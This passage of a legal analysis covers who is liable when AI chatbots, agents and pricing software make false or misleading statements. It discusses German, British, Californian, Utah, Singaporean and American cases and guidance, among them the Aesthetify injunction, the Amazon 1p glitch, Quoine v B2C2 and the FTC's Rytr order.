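The court prohibited Aesthetify from describing its directors by any of the three titles in its dealings with consumers. It threatened a fine of up to €250,000 for each culpable breach, or detention of the managing directors for up to six months (up to two years in total for repeated breaches). Aesthetify also had to pay the €260 for the warning letter, with interest, and the costs of the case. The association had not asked for damages, and no misled patient took part.

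The injunction did not depend on fault, but a fine for breaching it does, because the breach must be "culpable". If the filter failed and the chatbot gave the directors another false title, the association could ask for a fine, but a court would first have to find that the company was to blame. Testing and monitoring records could then protect Aesthetify, although they could not protect it from the injunction.

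Fixing the chatbot did not prevent the injunction because German courts presume that a business that has broken the rule once may do so again. Normally only a signed undertaking with a penalty removes that presumption, so Aesthetify could probably have avoided the lawsuit by signing one. Its reasons for refusing are unknown, but a business that believes it cannot control its chatbot has an obvious reason not to promise to pay each time the chatbot repeats a mistake.

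The court's order is against the company, and it mentions the two doctors only as the directors who could be detained if the company disobeyed. DLA Piper incorrectly describes the doctors as the parties the court held responsible.

### What German lawyers made of it, and the appeal

German lawyers have mostly explained the ruling to their clients rather than attacked it. *A chatbot gone astray*, by the law firm Härting, comes closest to an objection. It points out that a business can hardly foresee every answer its AI assistant will give, and will often learn of an infringement only from the faulty answer itself. Härting thinks this "unpredictable risk" for the software's user makes a quick response all the more important. The criticism is fair up to a point, but not holding businesses liable would leave the public without a remedy against a false claim that the business benefiting from it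 could remove in an afternoon. For a first infringement, Aesthetify had to pay €260 and the costs of a lawsuit it could have avoided.

Marian Klingebiel, who wrote the German part of Eckert's *Liability for AI* (2026), says that whoever uses a chatbot on a website bears the risk that it hallucinates. She expects that this principle may spread to other fields, so that false statements about products, prices or delivery could lead to contractual claims, damages or fines. Martin Eckert, a Swiss lawyer, adds that Swiss courts would probably reach a similar conclusion, and advises companies to select, instruct and monitor their AI tools with care. DLA Piper sees the Hamm and Air Canada rulings as early signs that courts will in effect hold companies strictly liable (liable without fault) for what chatbots tell customers on their websites. Strict liability accurately describes the German injunction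 but not the rules on compensation, because *Moffatt* rested on negligence and the German Act allows damages only for intentional or negligent infringements.

Another German court has since reasoned similarly in a different field. On 28 May 2026, the regional court in Munich held that a search engine's AI-generated overviews are the operator's own content and not merely search results, according to the headnotes of LG München I (2026).

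The Hamm test could fairly easily extend to selling agents, though no German court has yet applied it to one. A seller who connects an agent to a shop starts it running and usually gives it instructions that the seller can change. If the seller of the invented kettle traded in Germany, a competitor or consumer association could probably have the "BPA-free" claim stopped without showing that the seller had read it. The test is harder to apply to a small seller who rents a closed tool and can neither edit its prompt nor add a filter. That seller still chooses the tool and can stop using it, but the defendant in Hamm could do far more, and the judges did not explain how little influence would still be "sufficient".

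The ruling is not final. The court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice because the case raised new legal questions about who is liable for a chatbot's false statements. DLA Piper wrote in mid-June that the case "remains on appeal", while CMS reported only that the court had granted permission to appeal. No decision on an appeal was known by early December 2026. If the case reaches the Federal Court of Justice, the judges could decide whether their 2021 ruling on the contract generator also covers software that produces text no person wrote.

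## British guidance and American statutes that bar blaming the software

The judges in Hamm and the tribunal member in *Moffatt* had to work out why a business is responsible for words its software produced. A British regulator has since published guidance on this question, and California and Utah have passed laws that stop a defendant from blaming the AI.

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces British competition and consumer law. On 9 March 2026 it issued *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, guidance for businesses whose AI agents answer customers, process refunds, recommend products or run marketing campaigns. According to the guidance, a business is responsible for what an agent does "in the same way you are responsible for what an employee does".

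The comparison with an employee covers more cases than Rivers's reasoning about Air Canada's own website, because an employer can also be liable for what its staff write on a marketplace or in an email. English law holds employers liable only for staff acts closely connected with the job. That limit would rarely help the deployer of an AI agent, because the agent does nothing outside its job.

The CMA adds that the business remains responsible even if another firm designed or supplied the agent, and advises it to discuss consumer law with the supplier before buying. In *Agentic AI*, the law firm TLT recommends checks on suppliers, and contracts whose warranties support compliance, audits and repairs. A retail chain can negotiate such terms, but a small seller who subscribes to a listing tool will usually have to accept the developer's standard ones.

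### Training, monitoring and correction

The CMA uses "training" to mean more than a model provider's work in building a model. It includes choosing the data an agent needs, writing prompts that keep it from misleading customers by statement or omission, and testing it before launch. A deployer can do these jobs or at least ask about them. For a marketing campaign, the CMA wants accurate product information, genuine discounts, prices that include all unavoidable charges, and labels on paid endorsements.

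The CMA also warns that models hallucinate, and asks for "a human in the loop" who actively checks the agent's decisions. In its examples, someone with appropriate experience should review the campaign regularly, particularly its public statements, but need not approve every step. An agent may therefore publish a listing that nobody has read, if someone reviews its work later. The CMA does not say how often to review, or how large a sample would be enough for a shop with ten thousand listings.

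If the checks reveal a problem, the business should act quickly, for example by changing the prompt. Speed matters most when the agent reaches many people or vulnerable customers. Aesthetify would have done well here because it switched its chatbot off at once.

The guidance is less clear about whether being careful protects a business. The CMA writes that a business "may break the law" if it fails to train its agent properly or to correct it quickly, which suggests that a business that did both would be safe, but also that the business is ultimately responsible if the agent does something illegal. The statute behind the guidance mostly supports the second, stricter reading.

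### The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act

The unfair trading rules of the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* have applied since 6 April 2025. They replaced regulations from 2008 but kept most of the substance, according to the CMA's general guidance, *Unfair commercial practices*. The Act prohibits unfair commercial practices, including a single false listing. A commercial practice is any act or omission by a trader that relates to promoting or supplying a product to consumers, whether the product is the trader's own or another trader's.

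A practice is unfair if it involves false or misleading information and is likely to cause the average consumer to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. Even clicking through to a website can count as such a decision, and the CMA need not show that any customer actually did so. A business can break this rule without being careless or knowing that the information is false or misleading, so testing an agent does not excuse a false claim, though it makes one less likely.

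Aesthetify's argument that the agent's sentence was not its own act looks even weaker in Britain than in Germany. The Act covers traders who act "through another person", which does not settle the matter because software is not a person. But a court could still treat the agent as a means by which the trader itself acts, as the Hamm judges did. It could also rely on the word "omission", because a trader who leaves a false listing online has failed to prevent it, whoever wrote it.

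Care does matter elsewhere in the Act. A trader also acts unfairly if it falls short of the skill and care that consumers may reasonably expect and this is likely to affect their decisions. A seller who connects an untested agent to a shop might breach that rule too. Misleading consumers can also be a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, but the Act offers a due diligence defence. The defendant must prove that the offence was due to a mistake, an accident, another person or some other cause beyond its control, and that it took all reasonable precautions. Records of tests and checks would then be very valuable evidence. The defence applies only to criminal charges, so it does not protect a business from the CMA's civil fines.

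A defendant who wants to blame another person must normally identify that person to the prosecutor at least seven clear days before the hearing. That person can be the agent's developer but not the agent itself. Under section 239, anyone whose act or omission caused a trader's offence also commits the offence, whether or not they are a trader, and even if the trader escapes liability through the due diligence defence. A developer whose update made a listing tool invent safety claims could in principle be prosecuted, although it could also plead due diligence. Prosecuting an AI developer this way would be a considerable step, and the prosecutor would have to show that the false claim was due to something the developer did or failed to do, not merely that its product was involved.

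### A regulator that decides its own cases

Part 3 of the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* lets the CMA investigate a suspected breach, decide whether it happened and impose a fine without first going to court. The practice must harm consumers collectively, though a single act can do that. The CMA sends a provisional notice with its grounds, the changes it wants and any fine it proposes, and the business can reply in writing or in person. If the CMA is still satisfied there was a breach, it can issue a final notice ordering the business to stop, pay a fine and, where appropriate, compensate customers. The business can appeal.

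The maximum fine is £300,000 or 10 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the CMA's guidance on agents. The fixed sum matters more to small firms because it is the higher figure until turnover exceeds £3 million, though most commentary mentions only the percentage. A seller with sales of £400,000 a year could in theory be fined £300,000, or three-quarters of its sales, although the CMA would be unlikely to start with such a case.

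The British seller whose agent described a kettle as "BPA-free" would not help its case by telling the CMA that nobody had asked for the claim, or that the software firm should have prevented it. It could argue that the claim was true, that it would not have affected the average buyer, or that it did not harm consumers collectively. The first argument needs evidence. If the CMA chose to go to court instead, the judge could require proof of the claim and treat it as inaccurate if the seller had none. If the agent made the claim up, it will not have relied on a test certificate that the seller could produce.

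The seller could also suggest that the CMA pursue someone else. When several traders are involved in promoting one product, the CMA says it considers which of them it is appropriate to investigate and which is best placed to fix the problem. The definition of a trader includes anyone acting on another business's behalf, so a software firm that runs the agent for its customers might qualify. If the same made-up claim appeared in the listings of five hundred shops, the firm would be the obvious one to investigate first.

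The kettle's buyer cannot yet use the Act's rights of redress because those sections are not in force. Until they are, the corresponding part of the 2008 regulations still applies.

### No decision on AI-written content yet

No known decision under the Act has depended on content written by an AI system. In *Direct consumer enforcement*, Emma Cochrane (2026), who heads the CMA's consumer protection work, counted 20 investigations by mid-October. Since April the CMA had settled seven cases and imposed fines of more than £11.8 million. The cases she describes concern hidden charges, reviews, unfair terms and the presentation of subscriptions. In July the CMA opened an investigation of Microsoft that involves AI, but it concerns what the company told subscribers when it added its Copilot assistant to Microsoft 365, rather than anything Copilot wrote.

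More recent steps have not changed this. On 19 November the CMA (2026) provisionally found that the ticket site viagogo had failed to show the full price at the start. Five days later Meta launched Muse, a personal AI agent, in Britain. The CMA (2026) said Meta had made its terms fairer after discussions, and that terms for such agents should not surprise consumers about who is responsible when something goes wrong. Muse acts for the consumer, so that statement is only indirectly relevant to a seller's agent.

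A model may well have generated some of the text in the other cases. The CMA would have no reason to mention this, because authorship does not affect whether a hidden charge or a false discount is unlawful.

### California's ban on the autonomy defence

California's Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316) became law on 13 October 2025 and added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code. LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025) records a final Assembly vote of 78 to 0. Under the section, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46* reproduces the definition of AI, which covers machine-based systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs. A listing writer built on a language model clearly fits that definition.

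The January version of California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) contained the ban without limits. The technology industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce objected that courts might exclude all evidence about an AI system, even evidence that the system had not caused the harm or that another firm was to blame. The objection was fair, and the legislature met it. The final text, printed in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, lets a defendant raise every other defence, including evidence on causation and foreseeability, and show that another "person or entity" was at fault.

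Suppose the kettle's listing also falsely says that the kettle switches itself off when empty. A buyer in California relies on this and leaves the room. The kettle boils dry and damages her worktop, which costs $900 to repair, and she sues the seller for negligence. The seller can no longer defend itself by saying that its agent made up the claim on its own.

The defendant can still dispute causation by showing, for example, that the buyer never read the misleading line or that a faulty socket did the damage. It can also argue that the harm was unforeseeable, though this will be hard when models are known to invent product features. It can blame the manufacturer's wrong data sheet, the software firm's careless update or the buyer's carelessness. But it cannot assign a share of the fault to the agent, because software is neither a person nor a legal entity.

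The line between autonomy and foreseeability is hard to draw. A defendant may not argue that the AI acted by itself, but apparently may argue that nobody could have predicted what it did, and a competent lawyer will recast the first argument as the second. The two differ slightly, because the first would excuse a seller who had never tested the agent, whereas the second raises the question of what testing would have revealed. But the same expert witnesses could give much the same evidence about how the model works in support of either.

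AB 316 also creates no new claim, so the buyer still has to prove negligence or whatever else she alleges. Because the section covers those who developed, modified or used the AI, the model provider, the tool developer and the deployer are all barred from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, though each can still blame the other two.

### Utah's narrower rule

Utah acted earlier. Under a provision in force from May 2024, blaming generative AI was no defence to a breach of consumer protection law. The Utah Legislature repealed the provision a year later and re-enacted the rule through *S.B. 226* (2025). The current version is section 13-77-102, last amended in 2026. Under the text in Utah Code's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a business cannot defend itself by saying that generative AI made the unlawful statement, carried out the unlawful act or helped to bring it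 about.

The rule applies only to statutes that Utah's Division of Consumer Protection administers and enforces, so it would not affect an ordinary negligence claim like the one over the worktop. The current definition of generative AI limits the rule further. The repealed version, in Utah Code's *Generative artificial intelligence* (2024), covered systems that interact with a person through text, audio or images. Now the system must be "designed to simulate human conversation with a consumer" and must produce unscripted output with little or no human oversight. A shop's chatbot still qualifies, but an agent that only writes product listings probably does not, because it doesn't converse with consumers.

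Under Utah's text, if the seller's chatbot tells a customer in Utah that the kettle is BPA-free, the seller cannot defend itself to the Division by saying that the chatbot made the statement. Every element of the offence must still be present, so the seller can argue that the statement was true or not deceptive. If the statute in question requires knowledge or intent, the seller can also argue that nobody at the business knew.

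If the same words appear only in the listing, the special rule probably does not apply, but this should not help the seller much. The chapter preserves all other rights and remedies, and no general rule of consumer law excuses false listings because software wrote them. It would be strange to give a business more protection for a published advert than for a private chat, though a lawyer might argue that the legislature, by ruling out the excuse for chatbots, meant to allow it for everything else.

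Telling customers that they are talking to AI does not excuse a false statement either. Utah requires a supplier to disclose this when a customer clearly asks, and protects suppliers whose chatbots disclose it at the start and throughout the conversation, but that protection covers only the duty to disclose. The chapter's fines of up to $2,500 per violation apply only to breaches of the chapter itself, such as a failure to disclose, so any penalty for the false statement has to come from the statute it violated.

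### Is any of this new?

These rules arguably add little to existing law. The CMA starts from the position that consumer law applies whether or not a human takes the decision, which Linklaters' *Custobots and consumer law* describes as unsurprising. The Californian legislature's own staff came close to conceding the point in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025), which explains that negligence law already holds companies responsible for harm from careless design, testing or deployment, and that there were "no examples" of a defendant succeeding with the autonomy defence.

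The analysis gave senators only one example of a company trying this defence, a Canadian case in which Air Canada failed with it. It quotes a BBC article that, like CBS News, misattributes the phrase "separate legal entity". The airline's chatbot was probably too simple to meet the bill's definition of AI, so the new section might not cover it.

Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* says that some AI developers had tried the defense, and Aesthetify later made it in full. One of the bill's sponsors, the Organization for Social Media Safety, wrote that the public could not wait "decades for litigation to unfold" while companies tested new theories. It was concerned mainly with harm to children, where the sums at stake might justify years of argument. Misleading listings need an early answer for almost the opposite reason. The sums are so small that a customer may give up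 as soon as a company's lawyers raise a complicated point, even a bad one. Moffatt had no lawyer, and the answer to the airline's argument came from Rivers.

The dispute in Hamm took thirteen months from the warning letter to the judgment. A rule like Utah's would have quickly settled the autonomy argument, but the lawsuit would still have gone ahead because the court would have had to decide whether customers believe chatbots and whether the association's questions were slanted.

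California's committee on public spending warned that removing a defence might improve plaintiffs' chances and lead to suits that nobody would otherwise file, at a cost of about $10,500 for each day in court. It therefore saw the bill as more than a restatement of existing law. The committee called the total cost unknown, but it would probably be small if the defence never worked. The bill may be more likely to affect settlements, because a defendant that cannot threaten a long dispute about machine autonomy has less bargaining power.

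On balance, the objection is right about the substance of the law, but the reply is right that the statutes are useful, because they remove a poor argument before anyone has to pay an expert to refute it. Utah's statute removes the argument more completely but applies to fewer kinds of software and fewer claims. California's covers far more but still lets defendants make part of the argument by disputing foreseeability, which was probably necessary to be fair to those with a real defense.

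The British guidance cannot remove a defence, because it is only the regulator's view of the law. It still carries weight, because the same regulator, the CMA, makes the first decision and sets the fine. The CMA is not certain that restating the law will be enough. In *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), a research paper published the same day as the guidance, it says that AI agents raise the question of whether the present tools for protecting consumers are "fit for purpose".

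## Wrong and misleading prices set by software

A chatbot's error about a refund rule or a medical title is likely to harm the customer, but a wrong price set by software may instead harm the business that uses it. If a seller's program offers a £25 phone for a penny, the seller will want to get out of the sale, and contract law decides whether it can. Consumer law applies when the program misleads customers by displaying a false former price or leaving out a compulsory fee. The leading examples of mistaken prices come from programs that followed fixed rules, so they apply to AI agents only by analogy.

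### The penny sale on Amazon

RepricerExpress, a tool from a small developer in Derry, Northern Ireland, adjusts Amazon sellers' prices to keep them competitive. Between 7pm and 8pm on Friday 12 December 2014, it cut the price of goods on Amazon's British site to as little as 1p. Fortune's *Businesses livid as software glitch causes their stock to sell* (2014) attributes the cuts to a self-reinforcing loop in which the software kept lowering prices. Such a loop can start when two programs with no minimum price try to undercut each other. The developer said that weekend that it was still looking for the cause.

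Channel 4 News reported in *Online sellers badly hit after Amazon 1p glitch* (2014) that Go2Games, a video games retailer, had already shipped goods worth £10,990.78, for which customers had paid £146.59. Go2Games' director estimated in City AM's *Small businesses make plea to Amazon customers over 1p glitch* that the pricing glitch had affected £358,000 of its stock. The company stopped the orders in its own warehouse but could not stop those that Amazon dispatched for it. Some sellers lost up to £100,000, according to a Guardian article that Manchester Digital republished as *Amazon sellers face financial uncertainty after 1p automated pricing glitch*.

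In *As vendors count the cost of the Amazon 1p glitch*, Stephen Palmer and Charlotte Bowyer debated whether sellers needed more protection. Palmer, who ran the retailer TV Village, said one customer in Kent had ordered 59 mobile phones, worth £1,500, at a penny each. Bowyer, a policy researcher, opposed new rules but agreed that outsourcing was especially risky when it covered both pricing and dispatch. She was right about that risk, because a person packing 59 phones sold for 59p would probably have questioned the order.

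Amazon said it had immediately cancelled the vast majority of the orders and would not charge sellers for them. It told sellers whose orders had gone through to ask the software company about compensation. South China Morning Post's *Amazon refuses to compensate retailers over 1p price glitch* quotes an email in which Amazon declined to reimburse Go2Games. Sellers complained that Amazon's warehouses were still shipping penny orders on Monday afternoon, almost 72 hours after the glitch. Those late shipments are the strongest ground for blaming Amazon, because it knew about the error by then and controlled the warehouses.

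The developer's website called its service "risk free and safe in every way". Under its licence, however, users accepted that the software might contain errors and that minor ones would not breach the licence, and they could not claim for lost business profits, according to *Amazon sellers seek recovery of financial losses*, a commentary by the law firm Edwin Coe. Bowyer described the terms more broadly, as leaving all losses with the sellers.

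Edwin Coe's lawyers doubted that the exclusions were enforceable, and thought sellers could argue that the developer had not used reasonable skill and care. Even if the two terms they describe are enforceable, sellers could still have a claim. A fall to a penny is hardly a minor error, and a seller who paid £20 for a phone and sold it for 1p has lost the cost of the phone as well as any profit.

The developer apologised but had offered no compensation by the Monday. Some sellers hired lawyers, although they worried that the developer might collapse if it had to pay. The outcome of their claims is not known. A minimum price would have protected them better than a lawsuit. At a minimum of £20 each, the 59 phones would have brought in at least £1,180. EcommerceBytes reported an earlier repricing glitch in 2012, and an Amazon rule on minimum and maximum prices that was due to start in January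 2015.

### When the buyer must have noticed

A seller has to honour a mistaken price only if there is a contract. Richard Lloyd, the head of the consumer group Which?, told Channel 4 News that under some retailers' terms there is no contract until the retailer dispatches or even delivers the goods. A seller with such terms can cancel an order it has not yet dispatched.

Edwin Coe's lawyers thought that the sales of goods already dispatched were binding on the face of it, but that sellers might rely on the law of mistake. In English law, a contract is void if one party makes a mistake about a term, such as the price, and the other party knows this or must have known it. In a 1939 case, for example, sellers of hare skins quoted a price per pound when they meant a price per piece, and the court found that the buyer could not reasonably have believed the offer.

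The customer who ordered 59 phones for 59p must have known something was wrong. A customer who bought one used paperback for a penny might not have, because Amazon sellers often charged that little for old books and made their money on postage. Even sellers with a good case would have had to pursue their customers one by one. Some customers offered to return the goods, while others demanded delivery. An American seller who stood to lose about $80,000 of stock wrote to his customers asking for compassion, according to City AM.

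### Trades at 250 times the market rate

The law of mistake depends on what the other party knew. This test is hard to apply if the other party is also using a program and nobody sees the price until after the sale. The Singapore Court of Appeal dealt with this problem in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020).

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and placed most of the standing offers on it. On 13 April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that placed those offers. The program could no longer read prices on other exchanges, so it stopped making new offers, and the existing ones gradually ran out. Six days later, because so few offers were left, the exchange's software calculated that two customers might be unable to repay the ether (a cryptocurrency) they had borrowed. It then bought ether for them at the best available price.

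The best remaining offers came from B2C2, a trading firm. Its director, Maxime Boonen, had written the firm's program to fall back on a fixed price of 10 bitcoin per ether if the exchange had too few offers to calculate from. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold 309.2518 ether, worth about 12.4 bitcoin at the market rate, for 3,092.517116 bitcoin. Quoine noticed the next day and reversed the trades. B2C2 sued for breach of contract, since Quoine's terms described a completed order as irreversible.

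Quoine mainly argued that the two buyers had made a mistake and that B2C2 knew or should have known it. Four of the five judges rejected this defence. They had no doubt that programs could make a binding contract without anyone knowing about it beforehand. An English court had concluded in 2007 that insurers were bound by policies that software issued automatically within limits the insurers had set. The majority also considered that the buyers had not been mistaken about the price. Both programs had worked as written, and the buyers' mistake was to assume that the exchange would not break down.

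That was nearly enough to decide the case, but the majority also asked what B2C2 would have had to know. Nobody at the firm knew about the trades when they happened. Because its program always produced the same output from the same input, the judges considered the state of mind of Boonen, who wrote it. They asked whether, when he wrote the program, he knew or should have known that only somebody acting under a mistake would ever accept his price, and whether he meant to take advantage of that.

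The majority also considered what the programmer, or the person running the program, learned before the trade. Otherwise a trader could discover a fault on an exchange and profit from it by leaving the program on. But Boonen had not known of Quoine's fault. He had chosen the fallback price mainly to keep his program running and to protect B2C2 from unexpected events, and had thought it unlikely that anyone would trade at that price. B2C2 therefore won its claim for breach of contract, with damages to be assessed later.

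Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, thought it made little sense to assess a trade by what a programmer had foreseen months earlier. He would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances of the trade would have thought. Such a trader would clearly have suspected a malfunction, since Boonen emailed Quoine at 6.15 the next morning about a "major Quoine database breakdown". "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", Mance wrote, and people who use them do not accept the risk of every obvious malfunction. He would have let Quoine undo the trades, partly because this would not have harmed any third party.

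The majority replied that the traders had chosen to deal through programs and had not reserved a right to review the results. That is a fairly strong argument against professional traders, who can write a cancellation clause. Quoine had posted a notice that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but it had not drawn enough attention to the notice to make it part of the contract. But the majority's test is very hard to satisfy, because a programmer who sets an extreme price in case something odd happens can nearly always say honestly that he had no particular mistake in mind. Mance's approach gives a more sensible result when the error is obvious and easy to reverse.

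### If an AI model chose the price

The majority's reasoning fits an AI model poorly. Boonen typed the number 10 into his program, so it made sense to ask him why. Nobody types in the individual prices that a language model chooses, and the same instructions may produce a different price the next day. The model provider does not know about the goods, the tool developer has written only general instructions, and the deployer may have asked only for higher profits. The trial judge in *Quoine* foresaw this difficulty and expected the law to develop, particularly for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own".

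Part of the test could still work, because the judges also considered what the person running the program knew. Suppose a dealer tells an AI purchasing agent to look for listings with obvious pricing errors and buy as many as possible before the seller notices. The dealer plainly intends to exploit mistakes, even without knowing which ones the agent will find. Leaving an agent running after learning that it had bought goods at mistaken prices would probably count too.

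The test works much less well if the dealer asks only for cheap stock and the agent discovers by itself that mispriced goods are the cheapest. The agent's log might even say "this is probably a mistake", but no court has decided whether that would count as the dealer's knowledge. If it did not, people who buy through software could keep bargains that they would have to give back if they had placed the order themselves. Mance's test avoids this result, because any reasonable person who saw 59 phones on a receipt for 59p would know at once that the price was a mistake.

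American law has long recognized that software can make a contract, but it gives less guidance on whether a mistaken price must stand. Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The act defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts or responds without review by an individual. Under the version in the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14*, two such programs can make a contract even if no individual knew what they were doing or what terms they agreed to.

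Under the official comments on the model law, a program is a tool of the person who uses it, and the necessary intention comes from "the programming and use of the machine". Proskauer's lawyers point out that this wording assumes the programmer and the user want the same thing. But a developer might design a shopping agent to favour a business partner whose prices are worse for the user. The drafters foresaw software that could learn and change its own instructions, but left the courts to adapt the definition.

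The model law's rule on errors would not have helped the sellers in the penny sale. It lets an individual who makes a mistake when dealing with a program, such as ordering ten items instead of one, withdraw from the transaction if the program gave no chance to correct it. The individual must report the mistake promptly, take reasonable steps to return the goods and have had no benefit from them. A shop whose own agent offers a phone for one cent has to rely on the ordinary law of mistake. American courts can release the shop if the buyer had reason to know of the error, unless the shop had taken on the risk of such errors. A court might decide that a shop took on that risk by letting an agent set prices with no lower limit.

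### Former prices and missing fees

A mistakenly low price mostly hurts the seller, so regulators have little reason to pursue it. But a false former price makes an ordinary price look like a bargain, and a fee that appears only at checkout makes the product look cheaper than it is. The seller gains from both even if nobody at the business intended them.

The FTC's guidance on former prices is in *Guides Against Deceptive Pricing* (eCFR, 1967), part of the Code of Federal Regulations. A former price is genuine if the seller offered the product at that price regularly and for "a reasonably substantial period of time", even if nobody bought it, as long as the seller was honestly trying to sell it. The FTC treats a former price as fictitious if, for example, the seller inflated it only to make a later reduction look large. Its example is a shop that normally sells a pen for $7.50, charges $10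 for a few days and then advertises a cut from $10 to $7.50.

British guidance is more precise. *Pricing information*, an official guide for businesses, recommends comparing the new price with the most recent one that was available for at least 28 days in a row. A seller who uses an earlier price should say so, and should avoid prices more than six months old. Ideally, the offer should last no longer than the higher price did. A companion guide, *Providing price information*, adds that sellers should be able to show that any price advantage they claim is real. Both guides describe the regulations that came before the 2024 Act, but the Act kept most of the substance of those regulations.

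Suppose an AI agent sets the prices for a suitcase shop. It offers one model at £60 for ten weeks. When a rival runs out of stock, the agent raises the price to £95 for three days and sells two suitcases. It then advertises the model as "was £95, now £57, save 40%". The shop adds a new compulsory packing fee of £4.50 at the checkout.

| | Price | Apparent saving |
|---|---|---|
| Advertised comparison | £95 to £57 | £38 (40%) |
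| Comparison with the ten-week price | £60 to £57 | £3 (5%) |
| Same comparison with the packing fee | £60 to £61.50 | None: £1.50 more |

The claim is misleading even though the suitcase really did cost £95 and the agent hallucinated nothing. Three days is not a substantial period by American standards, and the British guidance points to £60 as the proper comparison. The shop could argue that its agent raised the price because of a shortage, not to prepare a fake discount as the shop with the pens did. That would make the shop look more honest, but neither country's basic rule on misleading claims requires an intention to deceive.

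Software that changes prices every few hours creates a further problem in Britain, because it may never keep one price for 28 days. In that case, the safest course is to make no "was" claims, or to explain exactly what the comparison means. A developer could quite easily make a pricing tool block any former price that the shop's records do not support. This is easier than checking whether a suitcase contains a particular chemical, because the shop already has the price data and doesn't need to ask the manufacturer.

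The packing fee breaks a separate British rule. The older guidance treated a delivery charge added to the advertised price as a misleading omission. Under the 2024 Act, an offer with a price must state the total, including every charge the customer cannot avoid. If the seller cannot know a charge in advance, the offer must explain how the seller will calculate it. The CMA does not have to show that leaving out the fee was likely to change anyone's decision.

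The United States has no equivalent federal rule for suitcases. The FTC's rule on unfair or deceptive fees, in force since May 2025, requires businesses to show the total price from the start, but it covers only tickets for live events and short-term accommodation such as hotel rooms. For other products, the FTC must show that the headline price is deceptive under its general test. Some states go further. Since July 2024, California has prohibited most advertised prices that leave out compulsory fees.

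The FTC can normally fine a first offender only for breaking a specific rule. A hotel whose booking agent hides a cleaning charge could be fined under the agency's fee rule, but the guidance on former prices is not such a rule, so a first offense involving a false former price would not normally lead to a fine.

In recent cases, regulators have dealt with companies that use pricing algorithms but have not ruled on prices set by an AI agent. In December 2025 the American grocery delivery company Instacart agreed to pay $60 million in refunds to settle FTC allegations, including that it advertised "free delivery" while charging a mandatory service fee. The settlement did not cover the company's price-testing software, which had shown different shoppers different prices for the same groceries. Instacart ended those tests the same month, after public criticism.

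When tickets for the band Oasis went on sale in Britain in 2024, Ticketmaster released some standing tickets at a lower price, then sold the rest for much more once those had gone. Many fans believed that an algorithm had raised prices while they queued online, but the CMA investigated and reported in March 2025 that it had found no evidence of this. The CMA was concerned that Ticketmaster had not told fans in the queue how the prices worked. In September 2025, Ticketmaster promised to give fans clearer information.

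## Two review-writing tools: an American order withdrawn and a Chinese developer made to pay

Nobody sued the firm that built Aesthetify's chatbot, and the Amazon sellers who blamed RepricerExpress wanted compensation for their own losses. Neither dispute settled whether a developer itself breaks the law when its tool writes false statements for customers to publish. Two cases about software that writes reviews and recommendations come closer to settling that question. In the United States, the FTC banned one such service in 2024 and withdrew the ban a year later. A Chinese court held two firms financially liable for theirs. Users of both products decided what to publish, so neither product was an AI agent and the cases apply to agents only by analogy.

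### What Rytr's tool invented

Rytr LLC, a Delaware company, sells an AI writing assistant through its website. In 2024 the software had 43 "use cases", including emails, story plots, search adverts and product descriptions. From April 2021 it also offered "Testimonial & Review". The user chose a language, a level of creativity and a tone such as "convincing" or "critical", then typed a few keywords and received up to three drafts to copy. A $29 monthly subscription gave unlimited output for every use case.

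The FTC's *Complaint* of September 2024 gives examples of reviews the tool generated. When one user typed "this product" and "dog shampoo", the tool wrote a review in the voice of a thrilled dog owner whose pet smelled better, shed less and had a shinier coat. Another user entered a few words about a roof inspection, and the draft began "I am a roofer by trade" and described more than two years as a satisfied customer. The users had supplied none of these details. The FTC concluded that such reviews would almost certainly be false for anyone who posted them.

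The agency also had Rytr's usage records. Twenty-four subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 reviews. One had generated over 83,000 for particular packing and moving services. Another had generated 39,200 in a single month for "replica" designer handbags and watches, an average of one about every 68 seconds. Since one request could return three drafts, this subscriber may have meant to post fewer, but still far more than one person could honestly write. A third had signed up with a business email address and generated thousands of reviews of a business with the same name.

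The FTC brought two charges under Section 5. The first was that Rytr had given its subscribers the means and instrumentalities to deceive. The second was that offering the service was an unfair practice, which American law treats separately from a deceptive one. To be unfair, a practice must do consumers substantial injury, or be likely to. They must have no reasonable way to avoid the injury, and it must outweigh any benefit to them or to competition. Kelley Drye's *Amidst AI Crackdown Hype, FTC Stakes Out Aggressive New Position on Unfairness* lists the first charge among several features that made the complaint stand out.

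### The ban, its supporters and the first dissent

Rytr settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Decision and Order* of 16 December 2024 barred the company for 20 years from advertising or selling any service "dedicated to or advertised, promoted, or offered as" generating reviews or testimonials. Rytr had already dropped the feature, did not have to pay anything, and could keep its other tools. It could probably also have kept a general text generator that would write a review on request, provided it did not promote it for that purpose.

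The three commissioners in the majority thought the service's only likely use was to help subscribers post fake reviews. They expected buyers to waste money on bad products and honest businesses to lose sales to dishonest ones. Truth in Advertising (2024), a consumer group, supported them, arguing that ordinary customers have little reason to pay for help with an honest review, whereas fake reviews can be very profitable for a business, and that Rytr appeared to aim its marketing at companies and marketers. The group also cited the FTC's guides on endorsements, which require a review to come from a "bona fide" user of the product. Consumer Reports (2024) cited survey evidence that people, especially those under fifty, regularly check reviews before buying something new.

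The economic argument explains the heaviest users well but is less convincing for everyone else, because Rytr also had a free version, and a subscription bought for help with emails included the review tool.

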